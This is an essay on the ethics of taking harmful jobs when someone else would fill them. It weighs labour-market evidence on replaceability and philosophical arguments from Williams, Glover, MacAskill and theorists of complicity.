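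One objection to these figures is that no employer cuts a fifth of a job because the wage rose by 0.04%. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a 2014 post by 80,000 Hours, answers that the figures are averages. Most firms won't react to one person's decision, but a few will be close to the point at which they change their plans. If 1,000 withdrawals would eliminate 200 jobs, each withdrawal eliminates 0.2 of a job in expectation, even though nobody can tell which one led an employer to cut jobs.

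You can use the share as *p*, the chance of a replacement, in the earlier formula *h* − *p* × *r*. If a replacement would do 100 units of harm and the share is 80%, refusing the job leaves 80 units of expected harm. Taking it reduces harm only if you would do less than 80 units.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Share replaced | Taking the job reduces harm only if you would do less than |
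|---|---|---|---|
| Any above zero | 0 (fixed number of posts) | 100% | 100 units |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 80 units |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 units |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 20 units |

The no-difference version holds only in the top row, where replacement is certain. If you and your replacement would each do 100 units of harm, taking the job adds 20 units when the share is 80%, and 50 when it is 50%. For the less-harm version, being a little more careful than the next candidate is not enough, because at 80% you have to do at least a fifth less harm than they would to avoid adding any.

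An applicant will rarely know which row she is in. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd guessed that an extra worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, depending on the market, so when one worker withdraws, others replace between 20% and 80% of the lost labour. The 80% in the example is therefore the top of his range, the end that favours the defence. Measured elasticities don't narrow this down much. 80,000 Hours cites one estimate that puts the elasticity of the supply of nurses to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that puts it at about 0.1. If the demand elasticity were 0.5, the share replaced would be 88% on the highest of these figures and 17% on the lowest.

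The calculation also omits factors that could change the answer. It treats all workers as equally skilled and scrupulous, so it counts them without measuring what they do. It ignores what the displaced workers would have done in other industries. A lost job also doesn't always mean less harm, because employers may buy machines to do the work or ask their remaining staff to work longer hours. If demand for arms engineers is elastic because software can do much of their work, a refusal may eliminate a job without preventing the production of many weapons. The harm left after refusing is then closer to 100 units than the formula suggests, even though no person has replaced the engineer.

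### Evidence from workers who die

Resignations are a poor measure of how easily firms replace people, because people often resign when a firm is in trouble and would be cutting staff anyway. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) looked at unexpected deaths instead. Using German social security records, they identified about 34,000 full-time workers under 65 who died between 1980 and 2008 with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. All worked in firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. The researchers matched each one to a worker of the same age and sex, with similar education and earnings, in a similar firm where nobody had died.

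Some of the matched workers left their jobs for ordinary reasons, so after a year the direct loss from a death was 0.87 of a worker compared with the firms where nobody died. Total employment was down by only 0.34, so the firms had already made up about 60% of the loss. By the second year the gap was 0.12, and after that indistinguishable from zero. The firms made 0.40 extra hires in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third, and their remaining staff became slightly more likely to stay. About 90% of the extra hiring was in the dead worker's broad occupation. The new recruits were older and more experienced than the people the firms would otherwise have hired, and so more like the worker who had died.

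This is fairly good evidence for the filling premise for a single post. Most of these small firms had closed most of the gap within a year, and nearly all of it within two. But replacing people was expensive. The firms raised the pay of the dead worker's full-time colleagues by about 0.6% in the following year, apparently because those colleagues were now more valuable to keep. Jäger and colleagues estimated from the pay rises and the pattern of hiring that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. Surveys of employers usually put hiring and training costs at about a month's pay.

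Refusing an offer probably costs an employer much less than this. The workers who died had been at their firms for about nine years on average, and the firms lost much of what they knew. An employer loses no such knowledge when a candidate declines, and may still be able to hire the runner-up. But the typical worker in the study had done an apprenticeship, and a laboratory looking for a specialist in nerve agents may have to search much longer. Jäger and colleagues' model implies higher replacement costs where few local workers share the dead person's occupation, although the evidence on hiring in such places was mixed.

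The German results are consistent with a market share of 80% or less, because a firm that loses an engineer can be back to full strength within two years by hiring from a competitor, which then has to find an engineer too. Jäger and colleagues could observe the firm where the death happened, but not the last vacancy in the chain.

### Whether the next candidate is less scrupulous

The less-harm version also depends on the replacement doing more harm. If people who care about the harm avoid contested jobs, the remaining candidates should care less about it, and employers should have to pay more to attract them. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested both predictions in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*.

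Researchers asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with wages from a national survey covering 2010 to 2016. They had expected people to see weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and credit granting, among others, as immoral. After controlling for factors such as age, experience and managerial duties, industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4% and 14.8% more, depending on the choice of industries and raters. These are correlations, and the industries may have other unpleasant features that explain the pay. But the pattern fits tobacco companies' warnings to shareholders that their image makes recruitment difficult.

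The premium suggests that the people who take the work may mind it less than those who don't, which supports the harm premise. But it also gives some support to the earlier doubt that employers can easily fill MacAskill's well-paid controversial jobs, since distaste for the work may leave them short of candidates.

To test whether immorality itself was responsible, Schneider and colleagues set up a laboratory labour market. The 240 participants first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, but doing so could reduce a donation to a UNICEF malaria fund. The researchers classed the participants who lied only for their own gain, about 27%, as less concerned with morality. Participants then bid for jobs over 15 rounds. In some markets the job was to give a client honest advice, and in others it was to recommend the one option out of ten that would pay the client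 nothing and reduce the UNICEF donation.

Nearly everyone bid for the honest job, but the less scrupulous group asked for the dishonest one in 91% of rounds and the others in 62%. The less scrupulous were also more likely to be in work, at 76% compared with 50%. Wages for the dishonest job stayed higher, even though the people who refused it could see others earning good money every round. The refusals also left jobs unfilled, as markets for dishonest work averaged fewer than four filled jobs a round, while those for honest work settled at six.

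There is some truth in the idea that a refused job goes to someone less scrupulous, but it is only a tendency. On these employment rates, the less scrupulous group made up 27% of the participants and about 37% of the people doing the dishonest job. Most of the people who took that job had passed the honesty test, so an applicant who assumed that her replacement would be unscrupulous would usually have been wrong, at least in this market.

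Schneider and colleagues' model suggests a further reason for doubt. In it, people differ only in how much they dislike immoral work, and the jobs go first to those who mind least. If one more person enters and the wage falls a little, the worker who minds most drops out, because the job was barely worth it to him. A scrupulous chemist who goes into weapons research would then push out the most reluctant chemist already in the field. George's zealous rival would be among the last to leave. The runner-up for a job at a particular laboratory could still be a zealot, but he would probably find weapons work elsewhere.

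In the first experiment, participants had a practical reason to refuse a job, because refusing could prevent harm. Schneider and colleagues removed that reason in a second experiment, with 354 participants. Computer players took any harmful jobs that people turned down, so four were done every round. The work involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving money from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. A worker normally moved 0.60 Swiss francs per job, but could give up 0.20 francs of her own pay to move only 0.40. Anyone who cared only about the difference they made should have wanted the job, to limit the damage. The more scrupulous participants still tended to avoid it, and the less scrupulous were about 21 percentage points more likely to be doing it.

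The two groups also behaved differently once hired. Across the gun job and a mirror-image job that moved money to the safety charity, the less scrupulous made the costly choice that favoured the charity 16% of the time, and the more scrupulous 40%. If those rates held in the gun job alone, a less scrupulous worker would move 0.568 francs on average and a more scrupulous one 0.52, or about 8% less. That difference is enough to justify taking the job in the experiment, where somebody always takes it. If the chance of replacement were 80%, the applicant would need to do 20% less harm than her replacement. Someone who made the sacrifice every time would do 30% less, but the more scrupulous participants usually didn't make it. The experimenters set the amounts, so the results don't show how far a real arms engineer could reduce harm. They do show how a more scrupulous worker can do less harm than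 her replacement, but not enough less to justify taking the job when replacement is uncertain.

To the researchers' surprise, workers made the costly choice 17 percentage points more often in the gun job than in the mirror-image job, even though the gun job attracted less scrupulous people. The gun job's higher pay may partly explain this, since the gap shrank to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for wages. Workers may also have been trying to make up for taking a job they disliked. Either way, knowing that a job attracts less scrupulous people isn't enough to predict how badly they will behave in it.

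The next candidate may also have the same scruples as the applicant and have talked himself out of them in the same way. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman let participants make small profits from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In some markets each person could trade only one unit, so holding back could reduce the total traded. In others any trader could supply the whole market, so no one person's choice would change the outcome. The share of people who attempted trades with tiny profits and comparatively large harms rose from 16% in the first kind of market to 83% in the second. Trade was just as heavy in groups made up entirely of people with middling moral preferences. These were traders, not job applicants, but the result suggests that a willing replacement may be an ordinary person who also thinks that refusing is pointless.

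### Jobs where the premises are strong or weak

The likelihood that a refused job will be filled varies a great deal between jobs. 80,000 Hours used the supply and demand model to make rough guesses about how many jobs one entrant adds to different kinds of work. The same guesses indicate how many jobs one refusal would remove.

| Kind of work | Jobs one entrant adds | Filling premise |
|---|---|---|
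| Capped numbers, such as places to train as a barrister or doctor in the UK | Close to 0 | Strong |
| Wages stuck above the market rate, such as garment factories with a binding minimum wage | Close to 0 | Strong |
| Transferable skills, such as banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Fairly strong |
| Work people particularly want to do, such as charity jobs | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Fairly weak |
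| Highly specialised posts that employers struggle to fill | Close to 1 | Weak |

A profession can move down the table as a career progresses. A student who gives up a place at medical school has almost no effect on the number of doctors, because another student will take the place. A qualified doctor who quits does have an effect, because training another takes years. A graduate who turns down a bank's training scheme is likewise easier to replace than a trader with fifteen years' experience of an unusual market. George's case is plausible on this point if the laboratory has a fixed budget for junior chemists and plenty of them are out of work.

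The harm premise, by contrast, is most plausible when the work is so widely disliked that scrupulous people avoid it, and when the post gives its holder enough discretion for scruples to affect what happens. Many jobs satisfy only one of the two premises. A junior clerk at a tobacco company is easy to replace but decides almost nothing. The only engineer who understands a missile's guidance system may decide a great deal, but her refusal may delay the missile by years. The less-harm version fits best where the employer has to fill the post whoever refuses it and the holder has real power over how people are treated, so it fits a prison governor better than a weapons chemist.

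## The integrity objection

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams argues that even if the laboratory is certain to fill its vacancy with someone keener on the work, this does not settle what George should do. He argues that the older chemist's reasoning depends on a mistaken view of what each of us is responsible for.

### Negative responsibility

Williams calls this view negative responsibility. It holds that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. He thinks consequentialists are committed to it because they attach value to states of affairs. They judge an action by comparing what the world will contain if someone does it with what it will contain if they don't, and it makes no further difference who produces the result. On this view, if George turns down the job knowing that weapons research will go faster without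 him, he is responsible for the extra research his rival does.

Many moral outlooks include a principle of impartiality, on which a harm matters no more when it falls on me than when it falls on someone else. Consequentialists extend this principle to who causes the harm. Williams sees the appeal of this extension, which can make consequentialism seem especially high-minded, but he thinks the high-mindedness is part of what is wrong with it.

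Williams accepts that Jim, whom the captain invites to shoot one captive to save nineteen, would be responsible in some sense for the deaths that followed a refusal. The victims' relatives could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented them. But Jim would not have made the soldier Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. The captain and Pedro have their own plans, and Jim's refusal would only leave them free to act on those plans. Williams therefore suggests looking at how their plans affect Jim's decision, instead of treating Pedro as a means by which Jim affects the world. On the consequentialist view, George ought to join a weapons laboratory largely because another chemist is zealous. If that chemist were lazy, the same view might imply that George should stay away.

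Other philosophers have gone further and held that someone else's choice can remove our responsibility altogether. Alan Gewirth's "principle of intervening action" is roughly this view, applied to cases where another person knowingly and intentionally causes the harm. Francisco Garcia Gibson (2018) offers a counterexample in *Two views on political lesser evil*. A driver is about to run over a man who can't see or hear well enough to notice, and you could easily push the man out of the way. You clearly have a duty to do so, even though the driver would be the one who killed him. This seems to refute Gewirth's principle, but Williams needs only the weaker claim that it makes some moral difference who does the harm.

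### Why commitments matter

To explain why it should make a difference, Williams turns to happiness, which utilitarians want to maximise. He argues that people mostly become happy by caring about something else, such as another person, a career or a cause like the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. He calls the projects that people identify with most deeply "commitments".

Utilitarians can welcome commitments, since people who have them may well be happier. But when a utilitarian makes a decision, he must treat his own commitment as one source of satisfaction among everybody's, and drop it whenever other people's projects outweigh it. Williams thinks it is absurd to ask this of someone who has built his life around the commitment. It would turn him into a channel that takes in everyone's projects and puts out the best available decision, and his actions would no longer come from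 his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on the person's integrity "in the most literal sense".

A utilitarian may reply that the calculation can include George's distress. Williams has two answers. First, if taking the job is for the best, the distress is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian has good reason to ignore irrational distress. Otherwise, a prejudiced majority's discomfort at the sight of a harmless minority could help to justify removing the minority. Second, and I think more important for contested jobs, George's reluctance expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and counting his distress does not show that the belief is false.

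The integrity objection is a good criticism of how utilitarians describe George's decision, but it doesn't show how much his commitments should count, or that they are good ones. His rival may be just as devoted to weapons research, and would then lose as much of himself by giving it up as George would by taking the job.

### Why George and Jim come apart

Williams says that the utilitarian solution "would be wrong" in George's case but is probably right in Jim's. He gives no rule that separates the two cases, and says that thinking about integrity doesn't solve either dilemma by itself. He asks whether it matters that Jim's captives are standing in front of him, and how far a person's objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed. If Jim's horror at shooting a captive comes mainly from caring about the captives' lives, that same concern gives him a reason to save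 nineteen of them.

Less is also at stake in George's case. Williams says that George's refusal makes the outcome worse only "on a smaller scale", whereas Jim's would cost nineteen lives. Jim would do one terrible thing and leave, while George would go to the laboratory every day and try, or pretend to try, to make weapons he has always opposed. George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, but the captives, as Williams remarks, quite properly have no interest in Jim's.

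Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot, so he can't be defending an absolute ban on certain actions. He says explicitly that rejecting consequentialism doesn't require such a ban, only the belief that the right action sometimes has worse results than another action would. Someone can believe that and still think any kind of action would be justified if the alternative were awful enough.

### Clean hands at other people's expense

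Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He prefers to answer the weapons scientist by looking more closely at the consequences. A scientist who turns the job down might find more useful research, whereas his competitors probably wouldn't look for any. A principled refusal might slightly improve the moral climate among his colleagues, and would let him campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and planned to work as slowly as he could without being sacked, he would have to keep up a pretence for years, and the dishonesty might spread to the rest of his life. He might also come to despise himself, which Glover thinks tends to undermine moral behaviour.

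But Glover admits that these side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. A scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work might still do best by accepting. That is nearly George's situation, and here Glover has to choose between the best outcome and what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle.

He takes the principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which Solzhenitsyn said that an ordinary brave person can refuse to take part in lies, so that even if lies come into the world and rule it, they do not do so through him. Applied more widely, the principle is that evil may come into the world, but not through me.

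Glover distinguishes this principle from an absolute prohibition. A person can think chemical weapons are bad entirely because of what they do to people, and still refuse to develop them herself. He also thinks absolute prohibitions are a poor answer to the replacement defence. To block every such argument, we would need a vast list of forbidden acts, ranging from weapons research to failing to vote. It is unclear how we would decide what to include, and a long list would allow no exception when obeying it led to disaster. A short list of very general prohibitions might do better, but Glover complains that nobody has worked one out.

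The Solzhenitsyn principle avoids the list, but Glover thinks it shares the worst feature of absolute prohibitions if we always give it priority. When it conflicts with the best outcome, we keep our own hands clean and leave other people worse off. He illustrates this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and her guardian angel starts to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When the other sinners catch hold of it, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks, and she falls back in.

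Glover has three further objections to Williams. One is that people can set aside a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Glover might feel revulsion at experiments on animals, then think about their value to medicine and decide that his first reaction was excessive. Another is that moral feelings are hard to tell apart from other feelings. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt. The last is that the Solzhenitsyn principle relies on the disputed doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. If Pedro were going to shoot only one captive, and Jim could shoot the same captive instead, the principle would imply that it was much worse for Jim to shoot than to stand aside.

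The first objection is fair, but it shows only that George could change his mind without losing his integrity. He might also think as carefully as Glover does and still oppose the work. The third objection is weaker against Williams than against the principle. Williams thinks the distinction between acting and not acting is important but too unclear to settle hard cases, and he relies mainly on the distinction between one's own projects and other people's. That distinction has difficulties too, since Jim may care as much about saving the captives as about not killing anyone.

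### Whether refusal is self-indulgent

Williams answers the charge that refusing is a way to keep one's hands clean in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981). He assumes that the refusal will lead to a worse outcome, and calls it a "cop-out" to insist that we can never be certain enough of this. He asks what would make the refusal self-indulgent.

Williams answers that self-indulgence lies in a person's motive. A generous person thinks about what somebody else needs, while a self-indulgent person thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image as a great Tristan. A utilitarian can have the same fault. If he abandons a dependant for the sake of the general welfare, he may care more about being a virtuous utilitarian than about any of the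 people he hopes to help.

Williams denies that anyone who acts with integrity must be thinking about himself in this way, because he does not regard integrity as a motive. People with integrity act from the dispositions and motives that are most deeply their own, and those are usually concerned with something else. George can refuse because he hates the thought of people choking on gas, without thinking about his integrity. If he says "not through me", he is being self-conscious about the refusal, but the words don't reveal his motive, which might be a cowardly fear of contamination or a hatred of cruelty. For the same reason, Williams doesn't think Solzhenitsyn's thought should be called a principle.

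I think this answers half of the charge well. Glover accuses the refuser of caring too much about himself, and Williams shows that the refuser need not be thinking of himself at all. But Glover also complains that refusing harms other people, and the harm is the same whatever the motive. If George's rival develops a weapon two years sooner than George would have, the weapon's victims are not helped by George having refused out of concern for them.

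Glover can admit that the motive is good and still reject the decision, because he judges people separately from what they do. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see an admirable trait that had too strong a hold on him. If he said that he had read an article by Williams and must keep his integrity even if that meant nineteen more deaths, the story of the onion would apply.

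Williams doubts that this separation achieves much. Suppose it is good that George has a deep revulsion towards weapons work, and that anyone with such a revulsion would refuse the job. Calling his refusal wrong can't mean that he should have deliberated better, because he deliberated as a person with that good trait does. Nor can it mean that we should bring people up differently, because people can't have strong attachments of this kind and also drop them whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Williams also thinks Glover's churchgoing example is misleading. A lapsed believer wants to be rid of his guilt about Sundays, but George stands by his revulsion, and even a utilitarian would usually want him to keep it.

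I don't think this refutes Glover, who can consistently say that a trait worth having sometimes leads people to choose wrongly. But it makes his criticism much milder. On his view, George has made the sort of mistake we should be glad people are disposed to make, and it would be odd to call him selfish for it.

A refuser can also reject the idea that keeping one's hands clean matters most. In *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* (1983), Thomas Hill points out that in a morally perfect world nobody would have to do a lesser evil to stop someone else doing a greater one. We face such choices because other people are prepared to do wrong. Hill calls the view that we must never do evil, even in these cases, "purism", and the opposing view "pragmatism". On Garcia Gibson's account, purism forbids even a small lie that would save someone from a murderer. The clean-hands charge is clearly justified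 against a purist. But Hill also denies that the lesser evil is always permitted or required, so rejecting purism doesn't commit George to taking the job. Garcia Gibson argues that in politics the lesser evil is always permitted and even required, but he allows that Hill's limits may apply in most other parts of life.

Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't justify purism. People who do a lesser evil know that they are doing it, but can only expect that it will prevent something worse. According to Garcia Gibson, Hill advises doing the lesser evil if it is likely enough to prevent a substantially greater one. The uncertainty still slightly strengthens George's case for refusing, because he would certainly be doing weapons research, while his rival is only likely to do it with more zeal.

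Self-interest can distort the case for refusing a job as well as the case for accepting it. Garcia Gibson describes a politician who is a thief and so persuades herself that punishing thieves is evil. An applicant with a comfortable alternative might likewise persuade herself that work she never wanted is wrong. Williams treats a person's sacrifice as some evidence that he isn't being self-indulgent. George does fairly well by that test because he badly needs the job, although his refusal would also hurt his wife and children.

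### Absent and mistaken commitments

William MacAskill thinks that even if Williams is right about George, few applicants are in George's position. MacAskill's own example of integrity is a musician who writes music she believes in instead of Christmas jingles. He then describes two kinds of applicant who can take a controversial job without giving up their integrity.

The first kind has no commitment against the job. Many people have strong moral views but no objection to finance or petrochemicals, and those who object to one lucrative industry can often enter another. A climate campaigner who couldn't work for an oil company might be content as a management consultant. Young people may not have formed deep commitments yet, and for them choosing a career is partly a choice about what to commit to.

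This reply is correct but incomplete, and it exposes a weakness in the integrity objection. If integrity is all that counts against a job, the people with the fewest scruples have the most freedom to take it. George's rival can work on chemical weapons with his integrity intact. The reply is less convincing for young people, because a job can shape the commitments of someone who hasn't yet formed any. A graduate who has no objection to an industry now still has to ask whether she wants to become someone who is comfortable working in it.

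The second kind of applicant has a commitment that rests on a mistake. MacAskill imagines a campaigner who hates the idea of working for a petrochemical company because she cares about other people and the environment. Her dislike is understandable, since most people who work there do harm the environment. But if she would cause no more emissions than her replacement and would donate her salary to fighting climate change, he thinks the job would serve the concern behind her dislike. Integrity would then require her to revise her objection.

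MacAskill's historical example is Friedrich Engels, whose deepest commitments were to communism. Engels worked at a relative's capitalist company, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing costs. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing. He challenges anyone who objects to controversial careers on grounds of integrity to explain why Engels's choice was admirable.

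Whether the reply about mistakes begs the question depends on the applicant's commitments. If the campaigner wants only to reduce climate change, and has misjudged the effect of taking the job, she has made a mistake by her own standards. MacAskill's conclusion includes this condition and is sound. But another campaigner may also be committed to not earning her living from oil. She could agree with all MacAskill says about emissions and donations and still find no error in that commitment. Insisting that it must be a confused wish for lower emissions assumes that only the difference she makes matters, which Williams denies.

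An applicant can test her objection by supposing that the job's effects are just as the defence claims. If she no longer objects, her objection was about the effects, and MacAskill's reply applies to her. If she still objects, he needs another argument to show that she should give up her objection.

George might not pass this test as easily as Williams assumes. Williams says that George opposes chemical and biological warfare, and lists its abolition as a possible commitment. Taken literally, this is a commitment to an outcome, and slowing the research from inside would help somewhat to achieve it. Williams's verdict is much easier to defend if George is also committed to taking no part in making such weapons. Most people who devote themselves to abolishing something probably have both commitments, and don't need to distinguish them until someone offers them a job like George's.

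Engels's example shows that a person can do repellent work without losing his integrity. But Engels chose the sacrifice for the cause he cared about most, and it doesn't follow that another communist who refused would have been confused or weak. His case is also very different from George's, since Engels's salary paid for the movement against capitalism and George's would pay for his household.

### Permission, duty or cost

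Integrity permits people like George to refuse a job, but not when the stakes are high enough. Jim's case makes a stronger claim hard to defend, because if integrity always justified refusal, he could let the nineteen die. It is equally hard to treat integrity as merely an amount of distress to weigh against the benefits, because people then couldn't rely on any of their commitments once somebody worse was available for the job. Somewhere between George's case and Jim's, the harm becomes too great for a personal commitment to justify refusing, but Williams doesn't say where.

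MacAskill's argument doesn't rule out permission to refuse the laboratory job, because he accepts that integrity may mean some careers are not obligatory. He can therefore think that taking the job would be the altruistically better choice for some applicants and still agree that they may turn it down.

The permission to refuse is most secure against the no-difference version of the defence. If the engineer's replacement at the arms manufacturer would do the same 100 units of harm as she would, her refusal leaves the victims no worse off, so nobody can accuse her of putting her integrity ahead of their welfare. Under the less-harm version, her refusal leaves them 20 units worse off. She may still refuse if opposition to the arms trade is central to her life, but she owes them a better reason than distaste, and the reason has to be stronger if the 20 units are deaths.

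A duty to refuse the job would need a basis other than integrity. Williams's claim that the utilitarian solution would be wrong for George is naturally read as meaning that George ought not to take the job. His argument about integrity more clearly supports the weaker claim that George doesn't have to take it. People can revise their commitments, or do work they hate for the sake of a deeper one, as Engels did. And a duty based on integrity would bind George but not his enthusiastic rival. If it is wrong for both of them to develop chemical weapons, the reason must lie in the work itself and in what they contribute to it.

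## Complicity when someone else would have done the same

Under the usual test, an action causes a death only if the victim would have lived without it. This test gives the wrong answer when someone else would have done the same. Suppose a gunman shoots a man dead one second before a second gunman would have. The victim would have died anyway, so by this test the first gunman did not cause his death. The second gunman never fired, so he didn't cause it either. The test therefore implies that nobody killed the man.

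Some critics of the replacement defence appeal to complicity, which is moral responsibility for a wrong that comes from contributing to it or taking part in it with others. If George helps to make a chemical weapon, he has contributed to it even if his rival would have made the same one. Unlike an objection based on integrity, this one applies to the rival as well. These critics think that many contested jobs are like George's in this way.

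### A cause that makes no difference

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) repairs the test with an idea from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An action also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present. Without the second gunman, the victim would have lived if the first had not fired, so that shot is a cause of his death. Likewise, without the other candidates for the engineer's job at the arms manufacturer, the missile's guidance system would depend on her, so her work is one of its causes.

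Thompson also recommends describing outcomes more precisely. We may find no individual whose conduct was necessary for the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill, but we may find several who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, the engineer designed the missile's guidance system, even if someone else would have done so otherwise. A defender could fairly say that the people under the missile don't care who designed it, but that point is about the difference she makes, not about what she did.

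Being a cause of the harm does not make the engineer its most important cause, or responsible for all of it. Thompson treats causation as a threshold. Once a person has met it, their responsibility depends on whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He compares officials who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for his decision, but we have to judge it against the alternatives he really had. This helps George, but the excuse rests on his own lack of options, and it would be just as good if nobody else wanted the laboratory job.

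It may also matter how settled the outcome already is. In *Two on Opposite Banks and a Jew Extending a Hand*, a correspondent asks Rabbi Michael Abraham about a lord who offers ten gold coins to whoever breaks a certain vase. A man called Yossi sets out to break it, and the correspondent asks whether someone else may break it first and take the money. Abraham thinks that if Yossi has already thrown a stone that is sure to hit the vase, the vase counts as broken and there is no moral problem in smashing it. But if Yossi is only running towards it, Abraham says breaking it is "certainly forbidden", even if everyone thinks there is a 90% chance that he will break it.

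A replacement for a contested job is much more like Yossi running than like the stone in the air, because he still has to accept the offer, turn up and do the harmful work, and he could change his mind at any point. The exception for the stone is also harder to accept when the victim is a person. Few people would say that a man is already dead because a bullet is on its way towards him, and that anyone may therefore shoot him.

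### The official's excuse

Thompson calls "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" the excuse from alternative cause. He thinks officials use it more than private individuals because organisations often can replace people. He objects that the excuse relieves one person of responsibility by pointing to others who would have done the same, but each of them could use it too. Suppose five engineers would all accept the missile job. Whichever one takes it can point to the other four, so if the excuse is valid, nobody is responsible for the missile.

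A defender might accept that conclusion and blame the company or the arms trade instead. Thompson thinks that individual responsibility has limits, because a large organisation may do far more damage than its members' faults can account for. But the missile case is different, because one engineer designed the guidance system, knowing what it was for and free to refuse. If the excuse worked, she would stop being responsible when four other people became available, and become responsible again when they found jobs elsewhere. It is plausible that her reasons to refuse vary in this way, but much less plausible that her responsibility for the work does.

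### Taking part in a joint wrong

Unlike the gunmen, who act alone, most employees contribute a small part to something many people do together. In February 1945, about 8,000 Allied airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden, which killed tens of thousands of people. Hardly any of them could have changed the result by staying on the ground. Thompson's test is awkward to apply here because no single crew's bombs would have been enough to start the firestorm.

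The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of a book first published in 2000, holds that all the airmen were implicated in the firestorm. They carried out the bombing together, and each meant to play his part in it. Kutz calls this a participatory intention and thinks it is enough to make each airman accountable for the whole raid.

Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, as Pauer-Studer (2018) sets it out, people are accountable for the wrong others do when they intentionally participate in it. They are then also accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes. Kutz rejects what he calls the Individual Difference Principle, on which I am accountable for a harm only if something I did made a difference to whether it happened. That principle is very close to the difference-only premise of the replacement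 defence, but it concerns accountability rather than what to do.

Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* brings out the appeal of this view. There would be something morally wrong with an airman who said that he had helped to kill 35,000 civilians for no military purpose, but didn't care because he had no effect on the number of deaths. This seems right, though it doesn't show by itself that he should have refused to fly. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own ought to care too, even though he has done nothing wrong. The difference must be that the airman meant to take part in the bombing, while the driver didn't mean to hit anyone.

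On Kutz's account, the engineer is equally accountable whether two people applied for her job or two hundred. She designs her part of the missile to work with everyone else's, so she intends to take part, even if she only wants the salary. As Levine says, the account has difficulty when it is unclear whether someone intends to take part. The canteen cook at the missile factory is one such case. Another is a chemist who joins a weapons laboratory to slow it down, since he pretends to take part while hoping the project fails.

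Kutz's critics doubt that intention alone can make someone accountable for a harm he did not help cause. An airman whose bombs, unknown to him, were all duds is to blame for trying to bomb the city, but it is odd to hold him accountable for the deaths in the same way as an airman whose bombs exploded. John Gardner, an Oxford legal philosopher who debated complicity with Kutz in 2005, argued that accomplices do make a difference, through the people they help. On that view, a chemist is answerable for a gas attack because the soldiers used what he made.

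### Grading the contribution

Lepora and Goodin (2015, first published 2013) also start from contribution in their book *On Complicity and Compromise*. They draw partly on experience of emergency medical work in war zones, where aid workers may have to compromise with militias. In a summary of the book with the same title, Goodin defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits.

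According to the blogger georgia15's notes on *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think a person can be complicit in a wrong just by knowingly contributing to it, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purposes or join him in the act. Kutz, by contrast, requires participants to act jointly. For Lepora and Goodin, how much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for contributing, how much she contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's aims.

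Replaceability affects the size of the contribution. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any relevant version of events. Many contributions are necessary in some versions but not in others, and for these they use a measure called centrality, which georgia15 quotes. We list the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate the share in which the contribution is necessary:

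centrality = probability of the ways that need the contribution ÷ probability of all the ways

If there is an 80% chance that the arms manufacturer would find another engineer, there is a 20% chance that the missile would not be built without her, so her centrality is 0.2. If her replacement would be equally harmful, she can also expect to add 20% of the job's harm by taking it. When a replacement is certain, her centrality is zero. On this reading, Lepora and Goodin concede a good deal to the replacement defence.

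But the result depends on how we describe the contribution. Someone has to design the missile's guidance system, even if it doesn't have to be this engineer. If we measure the centrality of the work instead of the worker, it is 1 however many people apply.

Lepora and Goodin may not need the measure for the engineer, because they separate people who contribute to a wrong from co-principals, who commit it together. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. They are co-principals, like the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery. Most gangs could probably find another driver, but the one who drove is still one of the robbers. A person's role can also differ from one wrong to another, so someone who helps to plan a robbery and then drops out is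 a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery.

Neither account settles the question for every job, but they seem to imply the following for people an employer or customer could easily replace.

| Person | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|
| Missile engineer who only wants the salary | Accountable for what the project does | Probably a co-principal in making the missile and a contributor to its use |
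| Chemical supplier who knows the buyer makes weapons | Accountable if the supplier means to take part in the project | Complicit, but less so if other firms would supply the same chemicals |
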